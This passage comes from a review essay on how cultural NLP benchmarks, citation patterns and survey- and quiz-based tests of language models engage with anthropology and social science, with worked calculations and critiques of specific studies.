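| Moral judgements become ratings or yes-or-no answers | 7 |
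| A country stands for a culture | 6 |
| The majority's answer counts as the correct one | 6 |
| The questions lack their social and historical context | 4 |

The table has 21 rows but only 20 benchmarks because one row is CoCo-LM, a method for pretraining language models that came out in 2021. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe it as a "pretraining objective" in an appendix. Removing it lowers the first total to 19 and leaves the other totals unchanged.

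Other problems are harder to fix. The text gives three examples of missing context, including BBQ and CASA (a test of how well web-browsing agents respect social norms), but according to the table, neither has this problem. The text also says that LLM-GLOBE, a test of models' values, relies too much on a few annotators, but the table contradicts this. For CASA, the appendix cites an unrelated paper on judging arguments that has the same acronym.

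Some of the marks are puzzling. SeaExam draws on school exams in Southeast Asia and BBQ's questions were written by hand, yet both are marked for relying on online platforms. Moral Stories is a model example of culture as dynamics, but it is marked for five of the six faults, including a lack of context. NormAd covers 75 countries and CulturalBench includes a question about a gift for a Russian friend, but neither is marked for treating a country as a culture. Adding those two would raise that fault's total from six to eight, above the total for moral judgements, so even the order of the rarer faults is uncertain. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't explain how many people did the marking or how often they agreed.

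Whether something is a fault also depends on the purpose of the test. A benchmark for stereotypes in the United States can reasonably leave out Nigeria. Taking the majority's answer as correct does little harm when nearly everyone agrees, as Susan Weller's informants in Guatemala did about measles, but it does a lot of harm when people split, as her informants did over hot and cold remedies. The table shows which benchmarks assume agreement, but finding out where that assumption was wrong would require checking the annotators' individual answers.

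The review is more useful for its individual criticisms than for its totals. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social rules, gathered explanations that show people reasoning in different ways, but still trained models on the most common answers. A developer could correct that without collecting new data. None of the six faults covers change over time, although the review opens with the criticism that benchmarks treat culture as static.

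### How often dataset makers use social science

AlKhamissi and colleagues say that benchmark designers rarely engage with anthropology, but their table records features of the benchmarks, not what the designers read or whom they consulted. Designers who have read a lot of anthropology can still produce a benchmark with all six faults.

Adilazuarda and colleagues write that none of the 90 papers tries to "critically engage with the social science literature on culture". In their introduction, they say more cautiously that most of the papers lack a critical discussion of culture and that a couple had begun to offer richer definitions. They also did not set out to label engagement with social science, so there is no record of what would have counted. For 2024, "hardly any" is probably a safer summary than "none".

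Chakraborty and colleagues recorded how researchers made their datasets, but their selection of papers affects how to interpret the result. They first found 180 papers by hand and by searching titles. A wider search that included abstracts produced 1,216 more candidates. A language model scored these for relevance, first from the title and abstract and then from parts of the full text, and the team dropped papers of six pages or fewer, which left 277. Doctoral students in computer science reviewed the combined 457 papers and removed 79. Of the remaining 378, 320 contributed a dataset.

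Chakraborty and colleagues sort the ways of making a dataset into four groups: people write or label the material, researchers adapt existing material such as exams or web pages, software translates or generates text, or the work starts from cultural research. Most teams combine several methods, but they start from cultural research less often than they use the others. Chakraborty and colleagues say that both value surveys and social science theories are used relatively rarely, but don't give a percentage. They see researchers trading conceptual rigour for scale and convenience.

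The selection process may have made social science look rarer than it is. The review excludes papers whose main contribution is sociological or sociolinguistic, such as a 2016 study of how people in different cultures use the same words differently. The 79 papers that the students removed included some of these, along with papers that only tested existing models on existing data. Even if all 79 had been sociological, they would have been about a sixth of the 457. But the automatic filter, which used a description of the same criteria, had already discarded more than 900 candidates, and those could have included many sociological papers or few.

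Both reviews also leave out the places where social scientists are most likely to publish work on technology. Chakraborty and colleagues took their papers almost entirely from the ACL Anthology. Adilazuarda and colleagues excluded human–computer interaction, where researchers have used ethnography since the 1980s, though they acknowledge its relevance. The evidence in both reviews is therefore about NLP researchers who build or test systems, and doesn't support conclusions about everyone who studies culture and language technology.

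In the 2026 review, "cultural research" mostly means the World Values Survey and frameworks such as Hofstede's dimensions. A team that turns Hofstede's dimensions into multiple-choice questions counts as having grounded its dataset in theory, though Abu-Lughod or Gupta and Ferguson would consider this an example of what they were arguing against. The review has no separate category for ethnography, so an increase in the use of cultural research might consist entirely of country averages.

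Native speakers and local experts are among the most common sources for the datasets that Chakraborty and colleagues examined. Their involvement probably prevents many plain mistakes. But native speakers usually answer the questions they are given, even when an ethnographer might have told the team that those were the wrong questions to ask.

The reviewers also disagree about what researchers should do next. Chakraborty and colleagues counted more than 100 datasets of cultural knowledge but fewer than 20 papers on improving what systems can do with it, and they want more work on raising performance on the existing datasets. If AlKhamissi and colleagues are right about the faults, a model could improve on those datasets and only become better at quizzes. AlKhamissi and colleagues want social scientists to help lead every stage of a project, from defining the problem to judging the results.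 This would be slow and expensive, and neither review has evidence on whether it produces models that give people better advice.

### Whether engagement grew between 2024 and 2026

People who write about the field now engage more with anthropology and sociology. Liu and colleagues built their categories on definitions from anthropology, and wrote of anthropologists and other social scientists, "They have been thinking about culture for over a century!" They define culture as a combination of ideas, language and social practices that develop as people interact "within a society". That phrase assumes the separate, bounded groups that Gupta and Ferguson objected to, but the definition does make interaction part of culture. Zhou and colleagues, one of whom works in a linguistics department, drew on linguistic anthropology in 2025, and AlKhamissi and colleagues drew on Geertz, Goffman and others.

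*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) asks researchers to model culture as "situated practice" instead of treating languages as rows in a benchmark. It still allows proxies, but regards each as a partial view. In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) draw on intercultural communication, which examines how people manage when they work, study or negotiate across cultures. They found that NLP papers use "cultural awareness", "sensitivity" and "competence" almost interchangeably, often without defining them or linking them to any social science theory. They acknowledge that their reading was not systematic.

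Nejadgholi and colleagues define awareness, sensitivity and competence separately, based on what a model visibly does. In their example, a user from Japan wants help apologising to an older colleague. A model shows awareness if its advice reflects the value Japanese workplaces place on formality. It shows sensitivity if it presents this as a tendency that varies between generations and companies. It shows competence if it changes its advice during the conversation, for instance when the user mentions that the colleague is an old friend. Most current benchmarks test only awareness. The distinction fits the anthropologists' complaint rather well, since a quiz with fixed answers can't show whether a model would change its advice.

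Some dataset builders have moved in this direction too. Nejadgholi and colleagues list several recent tests that use multi-turn conversations, in which the right reply depends on the relationship and the situation. Social science may have influenced these tests, or their makers may have chosen the format only because chatbots hold conversations.

Builders as a whole show much less sign of change. More than half of the papers that Chakraborty and colleagues read came out in 2025, after the main criticisms had begun to circulate, and methods based on cultural research were still uncommon. But some of those projects must have started before the criticisms appeared, so another year or two of papers would be a fairer test.

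There was also already some use of anthropology in 2024. In their review that year, Adilazuarda and colleagues mention an early version of the paper by Liu and colleagues, with its anthropological definition, and find the scheme "a little complex". Measuring the trend properly would require applying one set of labels to papers from both 2024 and 2026, which nobody has done yet. A rough measurement wouldn't take long, because Chakraborty and colleagues have put their labelled papers online. A researcher could plot the share that use social science theories each year, counting theories separately from value surveys.

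### Why authors chose as they did

Readers may not be able to tell from a benchmark paper why the team cited no anthropologist. Suppose the benchmark is a quiz about 40 countries. The team may not have known the arguments against such quizzes. It may have read them and sided with Inglehart and Hofstede, which is a respectable position within social science. Or it may have wanted to spend a year with families in Medan but had money only for six weeks of online annotators.

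AlKhamissi and colleagues blame the emphasis in NLP on scale and on things that can be counted, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe a trade-off that suggests a similar explanation. Both explanations are plausible, particularly because so many authors admit to weaknesses in their proxies. But both teams inferred the motive from finished papers, without asking the people who wrote them.

A paper can understate or overstate how much its authors drew on anthropology and sociology. They may cut a paragraph on Geertz to fit another table of results into eight pages, or add such a paragraph at the end because a reviewer asked for it.

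The reason matters because the remedies differ. A reading list would help only the first team. The second would need evidence that its quiz misjudges models, and the third would need a longer grant and a conference willing to publish a study of 12 households. Interviewing a few dozen dataset authors about what they considered and dropped would show which kind of team is most common.

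## Citation studies of language research and the social sciences

Citation counts give the broadest view of which fields NLP researchers draw on, because software can go through the reference lists of tens of thousands of papers, while reviewers who read each paper can cover a few hundred. Existing counts cover NLP as a whole or other large areas of AI, and none seems to cover cultural NLP alone.

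### Where the references go

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, examined about 3.1 million citations in almost 77,000 ACL Anthology papers from 1965 to 2022. They looked up each cited work in Semantic Scholar, a database whose software sorts works into 23 broad fields by their titles and abstracts.

Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. The average paper cited about 40 works, so sociology's share is roughly one work for every two or three papers.

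Anthropology is not one of the 23 fields. The list includes sociology, history, geography, art and philosophy, and the software presumably put Geertz and Abu-Lughod under one or more of these. The study therefore can't show how often NLP researchers cite anthropologists.

Even the figure for sociology is uncertain, because the software labels only about 86% of works correctly. If it wrongly labelled one in every hundred computer science papers as sociology, those mistakes alone would produce a share of about 0.8%. The software must also miss some sociology, so the true share could be higher or lower than 1%, but it is almost certainly small.

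The change over time is more reliable, because the same software labelled works from every period. Computer science received about 54% of NLP's citations in 1990 and 83% in 2020. Linguistics received 60% of the citations to other fields in 2000 but only 27% in 2020. Sociology's share also fell, while the shares of mathematics and psychology rose.

### The diversity index

Wahle and colleagues also summarise the spread of citations in one number. They take each field's share of the citations, square it, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1:

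index = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₂₃²)

The result is the chance that two citations picked at random belong to different fields. It is 0 if all citations go to one field, and about 0.96 if they are spread evenly over all 23. With rounded shares for the five fields above, the calculation is:

1 − (0.82² + 0.08² + 0.03² + 0.03² + 0.01²) = 1 − 0.681 ≈ 0.32

The other 18 fields have such small shares that their squares barely matter.

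According to the paper, NLP's index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, while the average for the 23 fields rose slightly. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives 0.57 as the overall index for outgoing citations, but the overall shares it reports produce about 0.32. It also describes a fall of 0.18 by 2020, which would leave the index at 0.40, but the highest value possible when one field has 83% of the citations is 0.31. The decline is probably real even if some of the values are wrong, because computer science's share of the citations rose.

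The index is a poor measure of how much NLP researchers use social science, because it depends mostly on the largest field's share of citations. If they doubled sociology's share from 1% to 2% and cut linguistics from 8% to 7%, the index would rise only from 0.319 to 0.321.

NLP may not cite itself unusually often either. In 1980 only 5% of its citations went to other NLP papers, but there were few to cite. By 2020 the figure was 40%, and in 2022 it matched the average rate at which the 23 fields cite themselves. NLP is much narrower than a field such as medicine, though, so one might expect it to cite itself less.

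Some areas of NLP cite a wider range of fields than others. Papers on multilinguality and language diversity, probably the closest category to cultural NLP, scored more than 0.10 above the NLP average on the index. Wahle and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which most NLP researchers thought their field should use more insights from other disciplines but believed their colleagues didn't care about this.

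### How deeply papers use what they cite

A citation count gives the same weight to a book that inspired a whole project as to one mentioned in passing in the introduction. Leto and colleagues, in *A First Step Towards Measuring Interdisciplinary Engagement in Scientific Publications* (2024), tried to separate these cases by recording the section where each citation appears. Researchers who cite a sociologist's work while explaining their method have probably used it more than those who cite it only in the introduction.

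*How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco, 2026) also covers the purpose of each citation. Its dataset contains 2,031 papers from 2014 to 2025 that combine NLP with computational social science, the use of computers to study social questions. These papers cite other disciplines far more than NLP papers in general do. About 40% of the references extracted from their text were to works outside computer science and linguistics.

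The team scored depth in three steps:

- Five annotators labelled about 1,000 citations with one of seven purposes, such as defining a term, supporting a claim, using a tool, or providing the basis for the new work. A language model, Qwen3, then labelled the rest.
- Two computer scientists took 100 pairs, each made up of an article and a work it cites. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the article engages deeply with the work.
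- The team fitted a statistical model that predicts this rating from how often the article cites the work for each purpose and in each section. They applied it to 34,956 pairs.

One article in the collection, about detecting depression from tweets, cites research showing that people living with depression use pronouns differently. Programs that analyse text often discard pronouns as uninformative, but these authors kept them because of that research. Sudharsan and colleagues count this as a deep kind of use, since the citation supports a claim and changes what the authors did.

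Such cases were rare. The model put 64.1% of the pairs at the lowest level and about 2.4% at the two highest levels combined. These figures include citations to computer science, so they don't show that NLP researchers treat social science more superficially than other fields. Authors in any field may cite most works only in passing.

Sudharsan and colleagues found that in every year except 2014, articles engaged more deeply on average with works from computer science and linguistics than with works from other disciplines. They show this in a graph but don't state the size of the gap.

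The results for hand-labelled citations are more mixed. About 11% of citations to other disciplines provided a basis for the new work, compared with 8% of those to computer science and linguistics, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for tools and methods, which accounted for 21% of citations to computer science and linguistics and 13% of those to other disciplines. Language researchers seem to get their tools mainly from computer science, and to turn to other disciplines more for definitions and for evidence to support a claim.

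The automatic steps were also fairly inaccurate. In a test on 168 citations, Qwen3 chose the right purpose 61% of the time. It did worst on citations that both support a claim and provide a basis for the work, finding two of the ten in the test. Sudharsan and colleagues designed this category to capture deep use of other disciplines. The model that predicts depth was wrong by an average of 0.48 of a level. Errors of this size could make the 2.4% figure considerably too high or too low, but the true amount of deep engagement is unlikely to be large.

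The ratings also reflect the views of two computer scientists. A sociologist might give a low score to an article that takes a scale from a sociology journal but ignores the argument about what the scale measures.

### Counts of newer papers

Wahle and colleagues' data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,962 papers on language models, nearly all from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 1,006 (about 25%) cited at least one work of psychology.

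Four of the ten psychology works that these papers cited most often are about measurement. They include Joseph Fleiss's and Jacob Cohen's methods for calculating how much raters agree, and Rensis Likert's scale for measuring attitudes. A team that cites Fleiss to report how much its annotators agreed has used psychology, but not necessarily any theory about people.

The sociologist Erving Goffman's theory of stigma was one of the three most cited theories among the works that the same study counted as clinical and social psychology, which shows how imprecise field labels are. Jiang and colleagues also list Hofstede's dimensions among the theories that language model researchers have neglected. Reviewers of cultural datasets, however, found that Hofstede was one of the main social science sources for those datasets, so theories common in cultural NLP may be rare in language model research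 generally.

Researchers in different parts of AI don't cite each other much either. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares citations among NLP, machine learning and computer vision with the number expected if authors chose works regardless of field. From 2022 to 2024, each community cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected. NLP researchers therefore overlook work in other areas of AI as well as in anthropology.

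*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that, across science as a whole, a standard measure of interdisciplinarity rose from 0.176 in 2022 to 0.199 in 2025. But this measure reflects the range of fields in which scientists publish, and a computer scientist can publish on a social topic without reading any sociology.

Anyone repeating the 2023 count would also need to look beyond the ACL Anthology. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), active NLP researchers published about 80% of their papers at the field's own conferences until 2020, but that share had fallen to 63% by 2025. General machine learning conferences gained most of the difference.

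### Company papers and AI safety

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, compared papers at ten leading AI conferences by who paid for the research. Between 2018 and 2022, 77% of the citations made by papers that acknowledged company funding went to ten fields, eight of them in computer science. The figure was 75% for papers with public or non-profit funding and 72% for papers that acknowledged no funding.

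These gaps are small, and the method may exaggerate them. The ten fields are the ones that company-funded papers cited most, which makes those papers look more concentrated than the rest. Company-funded papers also had a different mix of subjects, with NLP the largest. The comparison is based on acknowledgements, not on where authors worked, and Google employees may not thank Google for a grant, so their paper could end up in the unfunded group. The study therefore gives little reason to think that company researchers read more narrowly than academics.

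There seems to be no published count of how often research in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, cites anthropology or sociology. The closest substitute is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), in which Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers. They chose co-authorship because they considered citations a noisy sign of intellectual influence. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) treats their results as evidence of relatively insular research communities, although it describes the study as a citation analysis. Social scientists interested in AI seem likely to work mostly on ethics, and if so, safety researchers have few of them as co-authors. This is only indirect evidence about what safety researchers read.

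Other researchers have read papers on aligning AI with human values instead of counting their references. Readers can notice a theory that the authors use without naming its source, which a citation count would miss. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) scores 94 influential papers on their philosophical positions, starting from four well-known ones by researchers at developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) examines 281 papers from the ACL Anthology, partly for the theories behind them.

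### Ideas without citations and citations without ideas

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing, or even knowing, its source. Jiang and colleagues give a possible example from the design of language models. Transformers rely on a mechanism called attention, which helps the model give some words more weight than others. Jiang and colleagues trace the concept to psychologists who studied selective attention in the 1950s, including how people follow one voice among several. Thousands of papers use transformers without citing those psychologists, though it is debatable how much the engineers took from them beyond the name and a loose analogy.

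NLP can also take up ideas from other fields indirectly. Wahle and colleagues suggest that NLP researchers may cite an NLP paper that itself cites outside work, and see no need to go back to the original. For example, a team that rewrites its benchmark after reading the critique by AlKhamissi and colleagues is using ideas from Boas and Geertz, but a citation count would credit only computer science.

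This explanation works better for some ideas than for others. A paper can say that customs differ between countries without citing an anthropologist. But most engineers don't know the arguments of Abu-Lughod or of Gupta and Ferguson against dividing people into cultures, so a team that took these arguments seriously would probably have to explain them and name a source. If citations to such work are missing, that is fairly good evidence that authors haven't used it.

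The opposite problem is ceremonial citing, in which authors mention a famous work to show they know of it. Language models may be making this more common. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models recommended works broadly similar to those people chose, but leaned more towards high-impact ones. An author who asks a chatbot for a reference on culture may well be given Geertz, and can cite his work without having read it.

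Citation counts provide the weakest evidence about the companies that make the best-known chatbots. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that the technical reports on GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA appeared outside the conferences they studied. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of nearly 17,000 papers on language models, which found that companies produced an outsized share of the most cited work but were less open about their models, data and methods. Even a complete reference list from a company's paper would cover only the research that the company chose to publish.

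For academic work on culture, researchers could get around the missing category for anthropology by searching for particular authors, such as Geertz and Abu-Lughod, in the reference lists of the papers that Chakraborty and colleagues reviewed. They could then read the passage around each citation to see whether the cited work affected what the paper's team built.

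## Experiments on cultural questionnaires and quizzes

Researchers have to run a static test to find out whether it works, because its reference list can't show that. A sound test should give much the same result when they change details that shouldn't matter, and the result should reveal something about how a model behaves outside the test. Since 2023, several teams have checked whether the two main kinds of static test, value surveys and quizzes, meet these requirements.

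### Giving a survey to a model

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) turned two international surveys into a test called GlobalOpinionQA. The test has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. One question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important.

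A language model gives each possible continuation of a text a probability, so researchers can read off how likely it is to pick each answer. Durmus and colleagues compared these probabilities with the percentages of people in a country who chose each answer. The model they tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the comparison with Americans goes like this:

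- Average the two sets of answers. This gives 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy.
- Calculate the entropy of each set, which measures how evenly the answers are split. For two options it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of one option. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 for an even split. Here it is 0.103 for the model, 0.978 for Americans and 0.747 for the average of the two.
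- Subtract the mean of the first two entropies from the third: 0.747 − (0.103 + 0.978)/2 ≈ 0.206.
- Take the square root, 0.45, which is known as the Jensen–Shannon distance. Subtract it from 1 to get a similarity of 0.55.

The same calculation gives a similarity of 0.22 between the model and Russians, so on this question the model is closer to Americans. But Americans and Russians have a similarity of 0.63 to each other, which is higher than the model's similarity to either, because the model's answers are much more one-sided than those of either population.

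Durmus and colleagues averaged such scores over all the questions. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond did bring its answers closer to that country's, but some of them were caricatures, which an average over many questions can hide. About 31% of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. When the researchers asked the model how a Russian would answer, it chose "unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "acceptable" 0.5% of the time, though 42% of Russians had chosen "acceptable".

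### Changing the form of the questions

If a model has cultural leanings, they should persist when the questionnaire changes slightly. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this in *Randomness, Not Representation* on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model 180 of the GlobalOpinionQA questions, varying whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option.

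For comparison, the average answers of 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes in form often moved a model's answers by more than that. One step on a four-point question is a third of the scale, so moving one step in the same direction on about one question in three would shift a model's average by about 0.11.

Human respondents also react to the order of options, and Khan and colleagues didn't measure how much people's answers would have changed. Even so, when a researcher finds that a model's answers are closer to Germany's than to Japan's, the result may only reflect the order in which she listed the options.

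Khan and colleagues also gave the models a decision to make. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then rated 600 pairs of letters, and the researchers varied four features of the task:

- whether the model compared two letters or rated each one separately
- whether it had to explain its rating
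- whether the scale had four, five or six points
- whether the prompt told it to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

Asking for an explanation had the largest effects, especially on the preference between long-term and short-term letters. The number of points on the scale mattered much less, and ratings on power distance hardly moved under any of the changes. Some effect sizes are hard to interpret because the measure weights each group's average by the group's share of the sample, so it can be large when the averages are equal but the groups differ in size. Not all the changes were trivial, either. The hiring manager's prompt mentioned an organization "focused on improvement and progress", which is a fairly good reason to prefer a letter about long-term goals.

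Khan and colleagues also tested the assumption that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. They asked the models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, and grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions resembled the grouping based on all six barely more than chance would produce. The same was true of the countries' real scores. Hofstede's dimensions are supposed to measure different things, so there is no reason to expect one to predict the rest. The finding counts against generalising from a few questions, but it doesn't show that the models' scores are less coherent than the real ones.

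Khan and colleagues also tested whether a prompt can make a model answer like people in a given country. With a simple instruction, the gap between the models' answers and the countries' answers was on average 6.1 times the gap between countries. With a prompt optimised by software, it was 1.9 times. They conclude that people from another country are a better stand-in for a population than a model is.

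That comparison is a strict test because it sets a model's single answers against national averages. If nationality explains 4.2% of the variation in people's answers, as in Hofstede's data, one real person would typically be more than three times as far from their own country's average as two countries' averages are from each other, so a ratio of 1.9 is not obviously a failure. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), by contrast, models gave nearly all countries similar scores, close to the middle of most dimensions, whereas real survey scores are more spread out. Depending on the model and the prompt, naming a country has produced caricatures, scattered answers or hardly any difference.

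Khan and colleagues' most striking example concerns the value of human lives. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had reported in 2025 that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Their method made the model choose between two outcomes each time. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whose life it would prefer to save for every pair of 11 countries, once on a four-point scale and once on a five-point scale that included "no preference". The model favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but chose "no preference" every time on the five-point scale.

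Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking came from the design of the test. The neutral answer could also be a polite one that hides a real preference, which the forced choice reveals. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that nobody should report either result without the wording that produced it. Khan and colleagues add that their work doesn't make such tests "fundamentally invalid". They want researchers to publish their plans in advance and try to disprove their own findings.

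### Snacks, seats and spoons

Quiz questions avoid the problem of opinions because people in a country can confirm the answers. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers everyday matters that seldom appear in Wikipedia, such as what preschool children eat as a snack. People from 16 countries and regions proposed questions, and the team kept 500 that made sense everywhere. Five people from each place then answered in their own words. A model's answer counts as correct if any of the five gave it, provided that at least three of them knew an answer.

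The gaps between places were huge. The 16 models averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English, 51% on Iran in Persian and 12% on Ethiopia in Amharic. Weak language skills explain part of this, because for languages with little text online the models did better when the researchers asked in English. Language can't be the whole explanation, however. GPT-4 scored 32 percentage points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, with the questions in Korean both times. (The team had trouble finding North Korean annotators, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

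*CulturalBench* has 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, all in English. One question is what people in Singapore usually use to reserve a seat, and the answer is a packet of tissues. In the easy version of the benchmark, the model picks one of four options. The best of 29 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 89.6% on this version, compared with 92.4% for people. In the hard version, the model judges each of the four options true or false separately and gets a mark only if all four judgements are right. On this version, o1 scored about 61%.

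The researchers found one reason why the easy version is so easy. They wrote a program that ignored the question and picked the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name, and it scored 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. A model could therefore get quite a few questions right just by picking, for example, the most Singaporean-sounding option when the question is about Singapore.

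Models did particularly badly on questions with more than one right answer, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use, where both chopsticks and spoons are right. On the hard version, the models averaged 50% on questions with one right answer and 21% on those with several. People's scores differed by only 6 points between the two types. A chatbot with this weakness may give a visitor one correct way of doing something and wrongly reject the others.

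The two quizzes gave different results on whether models from local companies do better on questions about their own region. In BLEnD, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had the best score on China. In CulturalBench, GPT-4o scored higher than models from Alibaba and DeepSeek on East Asia. The BLEnD result came from questions in Chinese and the CulturalBench result from questions in English, which may explain the difference, though the models were also of different generations.

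All these scores are old. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, nearly solved the easy version of CulturalBench, so current models have probably closed the remaining gap. Their performance on questions in Amharic about Ethiopian snacks is much harder to guess.

### The same story with more and less context

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, wanted to know how much context a model needs to judge behaviour. They took etiquette rules for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, and had GPT-4 turn them into short stories. In one, Michael has dinner at a friend's house and finishes everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed it. The model has to decide whether this is acceptable. It sees the story with one of three kinds of context:

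- the country, in this case Egypt
- the country and a general value, such as appreciation for the host's effort
- the rule itself, which is that guests should leave a little food to show that there was plenty

The third version makes clear that Michael got it wrong. A model can also answer that the behaviour is neither acceptable nor unacceptable, which is correct when the rule has nothing to do with the story.

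In 2024 the best models answered correctly 51% to 56% of the time when given only the country, 59% to 63% when given the country and the value, and up to 88% when given the rule. This looked like good evidence that models need context and use it poorly.

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in a recent audit, *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*. They ran a corrected version of the test on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They noticed that 797 of the 2,615 stories have "neither" as the correct answer because the rule belongs to a different situation. In one, the rule is about dressing neatly and the story is about greeting and thanking a host. A model shown only the name of a country can't determine that the rule is irrelevant, because it hasn't been given the rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash got none of these 797 right when it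 was shown only the country.

The results that Singh and colleagues publish for each kind of story make it possible to leave out these stories and recalculate the scores:

| Model and stories | Country only | Country and value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, all stories | 65% | 72% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, without the "neither" stories | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all stories | 56% | 63% | 90% |
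| GPT-5.6 Luna, without the "neither" stories | 80% | 86% | 97% |

Most of the apparent effect of context on Gemini 3.8 Flash came from a fault in the test. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna the rule still helps a good deal, mainly because it accepts many violations when given only the country. Gifts were the hardest topic for the seven models at every level. When given only the country, one model accepted all 22 stories in which someone broke a Latin American rule about gifts, and another accepted one.

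Current models largely solve NormAd when they are given the rule and it applies. Two graduate students who took the test with the rules scored about 96%. Models are still weaker than people at noticing that a rule is irrelevant, but here too the wording matters. Adding a clause that allowed the answer "neither", without defining it, raised the share of stories with an irrelevant rule that the seven models got right from 47% to 66%, though the prompt included the rule both times. Models were still sensitive to wording in late 2026, as Khan and colleagues had found with older ones.

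High scores on NormAd may also reflect training data, since its stories depend on rules from the Cultural Atlas, a public website that the models have probably seen. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas gives only the dominant account of each country. Its rule that clearing one's plate is rude in Egypt, for example, may not apply to a student eating at his brother's flat.

### Opinions that move

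The questions in the tests above don't include dates. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can follow changes in opinion. It used 408 questions that two international survey programmes had asked in the same countries in different years between 1985 and 2022. Six models, including GPT-5.4, estimated the percentage of people who gave each answer in an older year and a newer one. The researchers set aside the quarter of cases in which a model seemed to know least about the country's opinions, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for a failure to notice change.

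There were 10,360 pairs of years in all. Where opinion had changed more than slightly, a model's estimates for both years were closer to the survey from just one of those years in 80% to 87% of cases. Each estimate was closer to the survey for its own year in only 9% to 15%. When the change was large, models tended to get its direction right but underestimate its size. They were worse at this for political and economic questions than for family life. On the World Values Survey questions, they were also worse for the Middle East, North Africa and South and Southeast Asia than for Western countries.

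Saha and colleagues also show why a quiz with one correct answer per question is bad at detecting changes in opinion. In 1996, 70% of people in Bangladesh said that army rule was a very bad way to govern the country. By 2018, 39% did, and the share who thought it very or fairly good had risen from 7% to 39%. "Very bad" was still the most common answer, so a quiz that counts the most common answer as correct would have the same answer key for both years. The most common answer also stayed the same in 68% of all the pairs in which opinion had shifted.

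When Saha and colleagues left out the year, the models' estimates were closest to the newest survey in 46% to 48% of cases. They take this to mean that models don't reliably give current attitudes. But many questions had more than two survey years, so the newest may still have been the closest match more often than chance. That would fit a 2026 study by Yang Liu, Masahiro Kaneko and Chenhui Chu, which found that models align more with contemporary than with older opinion. Another 2026 study, by Yalda Daryani, Miranda Bogen and Madeleine Daepp, placed models on Inglehart and Welzel's map and found, like Saha and colleagues, that the models captured only part of the change.

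### Does a model act on what it says?

Most of the hotels that told LaPiere they would refuse Chinese guests had already served them. A model could likewise give one answer in a survey and behave differently when somebody asks it for help. Chakraborty and colleagues, in their review of cultural NLP, distinguish the ability to predict how people in a country answer a value survey from the ability to behave in a way that agrees with their values.

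Some evidence suggests that a model's answers to questions about a group can differ from how it responds to members of that group. Durmus and colleagues substantially changed a model's survey answers by asking how a Russian would respond. In Pourdavood's study, mentioning the user's country didn't change the values in Claude's advice. The studies used different models and instructions, and a user who mentions Nigeria hasn't asked for a typical Nigerian's opinion. Still, a high score for predicting Nigerian answers would be a poor guide to the advice a Nigerian user gets. Hofmann and colleagues found the clearest gap, between models' favourable statements about Black people and their unfavourable judgements of anyone who wrote in African American English.

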